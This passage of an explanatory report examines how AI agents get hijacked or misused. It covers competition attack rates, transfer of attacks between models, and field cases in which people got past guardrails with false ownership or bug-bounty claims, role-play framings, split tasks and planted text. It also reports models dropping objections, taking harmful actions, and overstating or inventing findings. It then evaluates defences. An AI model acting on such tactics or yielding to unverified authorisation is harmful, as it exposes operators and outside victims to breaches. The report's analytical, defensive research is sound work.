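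Planted text succeeded far more often than direct requests, at 36.8% against 4.2% for forbidden actions. Zou and colleagues counted successes per user session, so these rates are not comparable with those in the table. The planted-text scenarios also had different goals, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that an operator should worry at least as much about text planted in what the office agent reads as about the clerk's requests.

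More capable models were not reliably harder to break. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but about as vulnerable. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini.

### The 2026 competition on planted text

A later competition used only planted text and set a harder goal. The attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In one, an agent sorted a user's email, and the attacker's message had to make it mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read.

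Every model failed at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, 8.5%, and participants broke it on all 37 behaviours in the main rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, 0.5%, and they broke it on 13 of the 37. The other two Claude models had the next lowest rates, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5.

The average is also misleading for Opus 4.5, which faced about 12,000 attempts, or some 320 per behaviour. If each attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 30 of the 37 behaviours. They left 24 unbroken, so the failures must have clustered. Participants chose their own targets and probably put much less effort into some behaviours than others, which would explain part of the clustering.

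The headline rates understate how often agents took the harmful action, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply also concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. More resistant models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took it in 1% to 3% of attempts. For an operator worried about deleted records, the rate of harmful actions is more relevant than the headline rate, since the record is gone whether or not the user notices.

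The number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. For some models, the success rate increased after several thousand attempts. Dziemian and colleagues link this to participants discovering a widely effective approach and reusing it. The attempts were therefore not independent, because one success made later ones more likely.

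The most widely effective approach was a role-play that presented the task as a simulated environment with fake controls. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical versions of it, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This is the clearest evidence so far that a simulation framing can contribute to harmful tool calls as well as harmful text. It does not show how much the fiction contributed by itself, because the fake controls also imitated a trusted source of instructions, and nobody ran the same attacks without the simulated setting.

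Pressure was also among the more successful strategies. Attempts that promised rewards or threatened punishment succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts. But participants combined an average of four strategies in each attempt and reused their favourites, so pressure may not explain this small difference.

### Competition rates and ordinary use

A competition can prove that a failure exists. One successful attack on the medical clerk shows that the rule about patient records does not always hold, however many other attempts fail. Competitions also help compare models under similar attack. CAISI, which helped analyse the 2026 data, values them because people keep inventing attacks that a fixed test would not contain.

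The competition's rates measure how often attacks succeed, but how often an ordinary user will meet such a failure also depends on how often anyone attacks. Suppose the office agent reads 1,000 outside messages a day and an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. The agent will take a harmful action about once in 55 years if one message in 100,000 contains an attack, and about every 20 days if one in 100 does.

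Even that number may not apply to a real deployment. In the 2026 competition, participants could read the whole conversation before writing the planted text, and they knew exactly which tool call they needed. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that some normally run alongside their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

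The rates could be too low for a skilled attacker, though, because they average over beginners and experts, and a small number of participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. The rules also excluded attacks that develop over several turns. An expert who targets one company may do considerably better than the average participant, so 0.5% is not a reliable upper limit on that person's chances.

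### Attacks that carry over between models

An attacker can send one message to many agents instead of repeatedly attacking the same one. At a success rate of 0.5%, a message sent to 10,000 companies' agents would hijack about 50 of them. If all the companies use the same model, however, their agents will tend to fail together, so the message might hijack none of them or a great many. An attack found on one model may also work on others.

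Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks in the 2025 competition transferred to other models. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One simple attack, reused with only the harmful task changed, succeeded on 58% of the tested behaviours for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer more systematically by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

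Attacks therefore transfer mostly from strong models to weak ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that defeats strong safety training exploits something basic in how models follow instructions, while weaker models also fall for simpler tricks. An attacker who practises on a freely downloadable model would gain little against the strongest agents. Operators of weaker models face greater danger, because attacks developed against stronger models can also work on theirs.

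The transfer rates need some caution because only 44 attacks came from Opus 4.5. Participants also sometimes adapted an attack from one model to another before submitting it, which makes transfer look more common. Attacks failed fairly often even when the researchers repeated them on the original model. For the Claude and GPT models, the repeat worked at least half of the time, so a 50% transfer rate can mean that an attack works about as well on the new model as on the original.

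Layered defences can also share weaknesses. If the office agent and the model that checks its calls come from the same developer, one attack may defeat both, so the second layer will add less protection than it would if the two were independent. Neither competition tested such a pair, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Attackers who keep talking

Attackers can also persist within one conversation. After a refusal, they change the story, split the request into parts or ask for a little more each time. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, compared such multi-turn attacks with single prompts on 15 closed models, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table gives the success rates in percent for seven of the models.

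| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally safe when tested with single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often under multi-turn attack. Turning on reasoning halved Grok's multi-turn failure rate. The single-prompt scores did not show either difference.

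All three of Amazon's Nova models had multi-turn rates 26 to 35 percentage points lower than their single-turn rates. An attacker who may continue after a refusal should do at least as well as one who must stop, if both have the same goals and can open with the same words. The two sets of attacks must therefore have differed in content or difficulty, so the difference between a model's two rates does not measure the effect of persistence alone. Conley and Chang describe their analysis as comparative and make no causal claim.

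Of the five multi-turn strategies, role-play had the highest average success rate (29.9%) and gradual escalation had the lowest (20.0%). The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy, as the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points within each strategy.

These tests mostly measure what models write, and they were run without the filters or system prompts that a finished product would add. Conley and Chang note that their prompts probably under-represent attacks involving tools, so the rates do not measure the chance of a forbidden tool call. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the findings, which feed into its own security product, AI Defense, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). The report's call for protection outside the model favours that business, though the evidence from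 tool-using agents supports the same advice.

### Gains in newer models

Some newer models are much harder to hijack. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports results on Gray Swan's benchmark of planted-text attacks. The last column shows what the simple formula predicts if every attempt is equally likely to succeed.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Predicted for 15 attempts |
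|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. All three models resisted 15 attempts more often than the formula predicts. This again suggests that some tasks were easier to attack than others, although rounding in the smallest rates could explain some of the difference.

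Progress has been uneven. GPT-5.5 failed within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was barely better, and a smaller version, GPT-5.6 Luna, failed 43.9% of the time. Muse Spark, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic, failed 16.5% of the time. Anthropic published these comparisons of its own models with its competitors', but Gray Swan built the benchmark.

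Other tests had similar results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to 16% of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants had no chance to tailor attacks to the newer model. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that current coding agents did not follow planted malicious instructions when the instructions appeared as ordinary tool output, although the agents were not fully secure.

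A public challenge in 2026 shows that even a few written rules can hold up well when the model is strong. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret (Willison, 2026). The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt briefly listed things never to do in response to an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none obtained the secret.

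If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 straight failures would make a success rate above 0.05% unlikely, since at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Even a 0.05% rate would give an attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 further attempts. The calculation covers only the kinds of attack those 2,000 people tried, and defences with near-perfect test results have later failed against attacks designed for them. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder but still advises against deploying an agent where one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

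## Reported cases and logs left by attackers

Competitions record every attempt, but they use simulated tools and agreed rules. Evidence from real attacks is less complete, and some of it is available only because attackers were careless. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of prompt logs, the files in which coding agents record users' requests. The logs came from machines running agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Attackers had exposed them online by mistake, as Talos researcher Nick Biasini explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

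Some of these people were writing attack software, and some were running fraud or bulk email. Many were looking for security flaws, some of them legitimately. Talos concluded that guardrails gave little protection, whichever model or product the attackers used.

### Claims that nobody checked

Talos found that users usually just said they were allowed to do what they were asking for, often by claiming to own the target. Others said they were in a capture-the-flag contest, where players break into systems set up for that purpose, or a bug bounty, where an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. The table gives one case for each kind of claim.

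| Framing | Case in the logs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership claim | A user said that websites and servers were his own | The agent probed them and tried to guess passwords |
| Contest label | A user described live camera services as a contest | The agent found recordings that it could open without an account |
| Standing permission | A fraudster stored a note that all targets were approved in advance | The note applied to every later session |
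| Persona | A user set up an agent as a criminal hacker | The model resisted, and the user switched to another |
| Divided task | A toolkit called Hephaestus split attacks among more than a dozen agents | Talos found almost no resistance |

An attacker who stores a note granting standing permission doesn't have to argue for it again, because the agent reads the note at the start of each session. Dividing a task leaves the model without the information it would need to object. No agent in Hephaestus had the whole objective, and the instructions used neutral words for hostile actions. Its operators broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

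The persona case is a partial exception to the general pattern. The user spent a long time trying to persuade the model before he switched to an uncensored one, which lacked the usual refusals. The new agent then copied an app's database containing records of more than 1,300 users. An openly criminal character gives a model no innocent reason to help, which may be why the persona worked less well here than a plain claim of ownership.

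Talos's list of methods does not include urgency or rank. This agrees with the experiments in which claimed approval had more effect than stress. But Talos did not set out to count framings, and someone working alone with a coding agent has little reason to invent pressure from a boss.

Some of the claims were true. One user had a private bug-bounty agreement and gave the agent a file listing the systems he could test, those that were off limits and the reward for each kind of flaw. The agent helped him produce more than 40 documented findings. A model that refused everyone who mentioned a bug bounty would have refused him too. Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to serve professional testers.

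### When the attacker also runs the agent

In the office example, the clerk types the requests and the company sets the rules. Most of the people in the Talos logs ran the agents themselves, so they did both, and their victims were outsiders.

This is misuse by a user. The agent does what the person running it wants, but breaks the law and the developer's usage policy. Hijacking turns an agent against the organisation that deployed it or the user it is supposed to serve. The departing clerk who gets the company's agent to delete a colleague's records is hijacking it, even though he is allowed to use it.

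The same false claim can serve both purposes, but different guardrails can stop it in each case. A company can deny its agent the deletion tool, but limits in the harness won't stop a criminal who runs it, because he can remove them. Talos found one operator, apparently a French speaker, whose permission file approved 121 kinds of command in advance so that his agent could work with few interruptions. His tools collected passwords and source code from what appear to be 54 systems.

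The remaining defenses against misuse are the model's trained refusal and the provider's measures on its own servers, such as filtering requests and closing accounts. An attacker who runs an uncensored model on his own computer avoids those as well. The Talos logs are therefore mostly a test of the model's judgement and provide little evidence of how well a company's permission rules would hold.

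### An objection that one claim removed

The clearest failure of judgement in the logs concerns bulk email. The user was building a system to find out which addresses still worked on lists that ran to tens of millions of records. The system sent each address a harmless-looking notice about an account on a site called Tubely, recorded whether the message arrived, and kept the working addresses for later campaigns.

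When the user asked whether this was legal, the model gave a sound answer. It called the plan "phishing-adjacent" and distinguished cleaning a company's own mailing list from writing to strangers. It noted that people on a list named after a different company had never signed up to Tubely, so a notice about an account would imply a relationship that might not exist.

The user disputed the law. The model conceded the general point but kept its main objection, that the messages would mislead people without accounts. The user then claimed, without evidence, that the addresses belonged to some 50 million former Tubely members. The model accepted that the recipients were Tubely users, concluded that "the ethical question evaporates" and reversed its judgement.

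The lists still included the names of other businesses, which contradicted the claim. The model explained this away by suggesting that the names were internal labels for batches of exported data. The user had not said this, and elsewhere he had described the lists as separate audiences from other companies.

The model had evidence against this claim and had just been reasoning from that evidence, so it could judge the claim on more than its wording. More information might not have helped, since the model already had enough to ask another question.

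Even if the claim had been true, it would not have settled the matter. Talos found public complaints from 2009 to 2011 that Tubely took registered users' address books and invited everyone in them, so a list from Tubely's own files could include many people who had never joined.

The agent also did most of the engineering on the system. The user often specified only the result they wanted, and the agent inspected the server, chose a method and made the changes. It did this work poorly, and spent much of its time repairing its own earlier changes. Emails failed a standard authentication check for the whole recorded period, and Gmail began to limit them. The agent later drafted a campaign to promote a mobile game to the same audience, but the logs do not confirm that anyone sent those messages.

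### Resistance after the tool existed

In another case, the model raised objections late but then kept raising them. A user with little programming knowledge wanted software for a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic from many devices at once. He said he was testing protection he had built for his home network. The model built the basic tool after he answered its questions about the target.

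Later requests made the purpose much clearer. The user complained that devices were failing to connect, and these turned out to be nearly 2,000 Android televisions. By the time the model began to object, he already had a working version. The model kept objecting, although he insisted that the devices were his own virtual machines.

Talos treats this as a guardrail that engaged too late, which is fair, but the resistance had some effect. The user could not repair the software himself, so he had to persuade the model again after each fault. A more skilled user would have needed no further help. Talos reports no attack carried out with the tool, but thought he could start making money from it if he got the model to comply.

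The bulk-mail model objected early but then dropped its objection, while the denial-of-service model objected late and did not back down. An objection to an irreversible action is of little use unless the model raises it before acting and maintains it after the user replies. A test that records only whether a model ever objected would credit both models.

Some models did refuse requests in time. When a user asked one model to test a company's systems, it asked for a written agreement or the address of a bug-bounty programme. Another model would confirm flaws by reading data but refused to change anything on a live system, whatever the user said about a bounty.

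The same user could also get very different treatment from one session to the next. Across 64 sessions with a Brazilian Portuguese speaker who may have been a genuine security consultant, the agent refused once to help him run a dangerous exploit against a live website and once to create a form for collecting people's passwords. In other sessions, it carried out active attacks after he briefly stated that a site or server was his own. It also tried about 1.9 million passwords against a login page, without success. At one point the user acknowledged that a shared server did not belong to his target, but later sessions include password attempts against that server.

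### Attackers who posed as security testers

AI companies have reported the same pretext in more serious attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

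The operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play, but it is closer to claiming permission, because the operators claimed a job that would make the work legitimate and did not present the attack as fiction. The case is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a fictional setting.

The attackers also split the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The report does not show whether the false identity or the division of tasks mattered more.

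Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and the authorities, and improved its classifiers for cyber attacks. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), independent researchers disputed Anthropic's report because the company published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder.

A later attack on Mexican government agencies left more evidence. The security startup Gambit Security found extensive conversations with Claude among material publicly available online (Claims Journal, 2026). The attacker claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty. Claude balked when he added instructions to delete logs and hide the command history, on the grounds that an honest bounty hunter documents his actions for the report. Claude compared the claim with the actions it was supposed to justify, which the bulk-mail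 model failed to do.

The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed plan of work, which got him past the guardrails, according to Gambit. Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests. Anthropic's representative said the attacker had kept probing until something worked, which is the expected result of repeated attempts. SC Media reports instead that renewed claims of authorised research overcame Claude's objection. The two accounts agree on the outcome, but it is uncertain which framing worked.

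The extent of the damage is also in dispute. Gambit reported the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Gambit also said the attacker got advice from ChatGPT when Claude ran into difficulty, but OpenAI told Claims Journal that its tools had refused. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned the attacker's accounts. Anthropic said a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included internal checks that can disrupt misuse.

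Conversations with an agent are better evidence of what it attempted than of what it achieved. In the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. Investigators therefore have to check the agent's reports against the victims' systems.

Google has seen similar pretexts in requests to its Gemini models. In one case it describes, Gemini declined to identify flaws in a compromised system, then gave useful information after the user said the request was for a contest exercise. As in the 2026 competition, a story that had worked once could be used again, and the user kept using it for several weeks, in support of phishing among other things. Gemini's answers were text, so the case is evidence about chat safety more than about tool calls.

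Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers had Gemini play a senior security auditor or another expert while they looked for flaws in devices such as routers. It also describes PROMPTSPY, malicious Android software that assigns a Gemini model a harmless persona and sends it a description of the screen. The model replies with actions such as taps, and the software carries them out. PROMPTSPY thus combined a role with real actions on a victim's device, but nobody has measured whether the model would have refused without the role. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY and said it had found no apps containing the malware in its Play store.

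In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reported that it found no evidence that its models had given attackers new tactics or offensive capabilities. This is compatible with the other reports, since an agent can do a great deal of harm with familiar methods. The espionage group, for example, relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available testing tools.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking user who ran a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and had Claude score radio staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the user got around the objection by giving the weighting a neutral name and kept the scoring. Claude refused to provoke action against real people by naming them as militants, so the user attributed the material to anonymous sources.

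The same report includes a case in which a bug-bounty claim may have been partly true. One criminal claimed to have collected genuine bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If so, he could have shown an agent real evidence of a bounty programme. The agent would still have needed to know which systems and actions the programme covered to judge whether his requests were authorised.

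### Agents turned against their users and operators

In a June 2026 demonstration, the security company LayerX hijacked AI browsers, which can read pages and act on sites where the user is signed in. In the test, an honest user asked the browser to solve a puzzle on an attacker's web page. The puzzle was a game that rewarded wrong answers, so the agent learned to follow the game's rules instead of ordinary ones. By the end, the agent had copied login details from the user's work code repository and given them to the attacker.

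All six products that LayerX tested failed, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The credentials were in a plain file in a controlled environment, but the agents used real browsing tools to get them. LayerX's test and the simulated environments in the 2026 competition are among the most direct evidence that fiction can accompany harmful actions as well as harmful text.

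It is unclear how much the game contributed, because LayerX reports no comparison in which a page asked for the same credentials without a game, and it does not say how many attempts it made. The agents may have failed partly because they treated a web page as a source of instructions, regardless of the game. LayerX's explanation is that the agents stopped applying real-world rules. This fits their written reasoning, but that reasoning may not reliably show why they acted as they did.

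LayerX reports that OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report or ignored it, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. It lists Anthropic's status as "patch failed". LayerX notified the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. The products had months to change before publication, so the list does not show how they behave now.

LayerX recommends that browsers ask the user before reading data from a signed-in account. The prompt would interrupt this attack when the request looks odd, since winning a puzzle should not require access to a work repository. It would help only if the user reads it, and the figures suggest that people approve such prompts too readily.

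Ordinary business assistants can also give away their operator's information. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab tested a customer's support assistant before its release. The first 129 attempts asked the assistant about itself in many ways, including through role-play and imitations of internal messages, and all failed. The testers then specified the format of the answer without asking for any secret. This failed once and worked on attempt 131.

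The assistant then revealed which agents and tools it consisted of, what it had sent to those tools, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff. It did not reveal its system prompt. The information leaked through the assistant's replies, so this was a disclosure and not necessarily a forbidden tool call. The case still shows how narrow a written guardrail can be, because the instructions covered questions about the assistant and the successful requests did not look like such questions.

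The testers could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from the 130 failures. The role-framed requests that work on many chat models had failed here, and the calculation for Irarrázaval's email challenge would put the success rate below about 2.3% after 130 straight failures. But that figure did not apply to a new kind of request.

El Yadini argues that filtering the output is the only reliable fix, since software can remove internal data from a reply however the user obtained it. To protect its customer, Quarkslab built a mock health insurer's assistant for the published demonstration. The demonstration reproduces the mechanism but, El Yadini warns, not the success rates of the original test.

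Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal actor that used malicious instructions to make an AI company's automated testing system disclose the credentials it held, including keys for paid access to several companies' models. The actor then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in about four days.

Anthropic does not report how many of the thirty attempts worked. The actor wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it. The case still confirms that attackers reuse one successful method across many companies, as the transfer results from competitions suggested they could. It also points to a safeguard that would have worked regardless of the model's judgement, which is to keep credentials out of the testing system.

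### Why field cases give no success rate

None of these reports includes a count of all attempts, so they can't be used to calculate an attack success rate. Talos calls its collection significant but doesn't publish the total number of sessions or requests. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. That sample is large, but it leaves out people Anthropic missed and people who gave up after a refusal without attracting attention.

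Suppose 1,000 people falsely claim ownership and an agent refuses 950 of them. The 50 who succeed keep working and leave long logs, while most of the others quit after a few messages. If researchers recover logs from 20 of the successful users and 5 of the refused ones, the claim will seem to have worked 80% of the time, although its true success rate was 5%.

Selection could also hide successes. The Talos logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may get more out of their agents without leaving anything to find. It is therefore unclear whether the available cases overstate or understate attackers' success overall, though cases in which an agent refused are the least likely to be published.

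Publishers then choose which of their cases to report. Anthropic states that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. Claims Journal reported that Gambit released its Mexican findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Cisco, LayerX and Quarkslab have a commercial interest in showing that built-in guardrails fail. AI developers have reasons to publicise attacks they stopped, and they control most of the data on attacks they failed to stop.

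Readers can also seldom use field reports to compare models. Talos often refers to "AI" or "the model" without naming a version, so a reported failure may come from a model that its developer has since replaced. In the cases it published, Anthropic found almost no misuse of its Fable and Mythos-class models; the one exception involved illicit copying of a model's abilities. Those models have stronger safeguards, but attackers had also had less time to try them. Without a count of attempts, readers cannot tell how much each factor explains the low misuse.

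## Tests of defences

In the office example, suppose the clerk has no right to delete records. He asks the agent to delete supplier record 4417 and falsely says the director has approved it. Each layer of defence checks a different part of this request, and most never check whether the claim is true. In the table, a guard model is a second model that screens text or actions for the first.

| Layer | What it checks | Effect on the false claim |
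|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions | The request, as the model understands it | Helps only if the model doubts the clerk |
| Training to rank instructions by source | Whether text comes from the operator, the user or a tool | Little, because the clerk is a genuine user |
| Training on red-team examples | Resemblance to attacks seen in training | Helps if the claim sounds like one of them |
| Guard model for text | The wording of messages and tool results | Little, because the claim is ordinary office language |
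| Guard model for actions | Whether the call fits what the user asked for | May take the claim as consent |
| Human approval | What the reviewer knows and notices | None if the clerk is the reviewer |
| Permission lookup | The clerk's recorded rights | Blocks the deletion |
| Sandbox | Which files and networks a program can reach | None if the agent needs the database for its work |
| CaMeL and similar designs | Whether untrusted text chose the action | None by itself, because the design trusts the user |

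The permission lookup is ordinary software. The harness takes the clerk's identity u from his login, and the action a and record r from the tool call. It then consults the company's list of rights:

decision = R(u, a, r)

The clerk may persuade the model to request the deletion, but R doesn't take his story as an input, so the harness gives the same answer whether he mentions the director, an emergency or a training exercise. Trying again with different wording doesn't help him either.

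The lookup can still fail if the list is out of date, or if the clerk uses a colleague's login or abuses his own right to delete records. It also creates work, because a director who really approves a deletion has to record the approval where the harness can find it. None of the evaluations below tests this exact lookup, so the case for it is based on how it works.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test replays previously collected attacks, while an adaptive attacker revises the attack until it gets past the particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The table gives some of the results.

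| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on harmful requests | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
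| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69% of them.

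These rates show whether a determined attacker can beat a defence, but not how often an ordinary attacker will. The attackers had large computing budgets, and those facing a detector could see its confidence score, whereas the clerk could not. The tests used different benchmarks, so the table does not rank the defences. None of the 12 defences was a permission rule or a sandbox.

Even new fixed attacks can change a test's result. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), every set-up, including one with no defence, had an attack success rate of zero on selected older test cases. On newly generated cases, the rate without a defence was 17.5%. All reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been only about 40 new cases. Small differences between defences in this test therefore mean little.

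### Instructions and training

Safety instructions are easy to add, and they greatly reduced forbidden calls in both the GAP benchmark and *Lumen-bench*. But those experiments didn't test attackers who adapt to the instructions. Nasr and colleagues found that adding prompt-based defences to a model made no measurable difference to which kinds of attack worked. A good prompt therefore mostly helps with careless users and unsophisticated attackers.

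Training can teach a model to give the operator's and user's instructions priority over text from tools. If a supplier plants the false approval in its record, a model trained this way should report the text without following it as an instruction. The results are mixed. MetaSecAlign's failure rate rose from 2% to 96% when the attacker adapted, and in *The Devil is in the Context*, a model from the same line of work had the same 17.5% attack success rate as the undefended model. In *INFUSE* (2026), however, only one of three added defences measurably improved security, and it was a defence within the model.

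The strongest current models resist planted text far better than these research systems. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time with all permission checks switched off. If that average covers the three Claude models in the test, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. However, the testers used a fixed set of attacks that they had optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

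Training on red-team examples has a related weakness, since the next attack may not resemble the examples. Circuit Breakers, which targets harmful text answers, failed against every adaptive attack in Nasr and colleagues' test. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed to generalise. In that work, generating new attacks against the model during training did help, but only against the same kind of attack.

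For the clerk's request, both kinds of training leave the decision to the model.

### Guard models that screen text

Some guard models are small classifiers that score a text for danger, while others are full language models that reason about the text before giving a verdict. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter guard model that gives separate verdicts on whether content is unsafe and whether it is an attack. Its developers trained it on synthetic prompts, conversations and records of agents using tools so that it could recognise attacks that develop over several steps.

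A guard model needs no change to the agent, but it can block legitimate work. In *The Devil is in the Context*, two text-screening defences each cut attack success from 17.5% to 7.5%, but the agent's utility score was 90% with PromptArmor and only 40% with a classifier based on the DeBERTa model.

Attacks that look like routine business are hard for detectors to catch. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector could have caught them only by flagging many more innocent texts. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem, though the researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. The clerk's claim would also be hard to flag without blocking honest requests.

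Attackers can also target the guard model. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used planted text to delay the guard's verdicts until the agents waiting for them stalled.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier that screens actions. Some actions skip the classifier, including read-only tools and file edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo. Shell commands, web requests and external tools go through it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission, which limits how long a hijacked agent can keep trying.

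The classifier's failure rate depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after fixes | 7% |
| 1,053 trials with a dangerous command | 11% |
| 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 17% |
| 128 scenarios with ambiguous permission | 81% |

The second row comes from a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate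 fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the fixes generalised, though Apollo did not redesign its attacks to beat the improved classifier.

The 81% figure comes from an independent test reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The scenarios deliberately left unclear what the user had permitted, and many of the risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier, so the rate is not an estimate for ordinary coding. Of the five tests, however, this one is closest to the clerk's false claim, which makes the classifier's evidence of consent unreliable. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to reduce mistakes about consent but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

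Anthropic has since added "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier should block even when the user asks for them. An operator could add the deletion of supplier records to these. The classifier would still have to recognise an action as a deletion, but it would no longer have to assess whether the clerk's claims were true.

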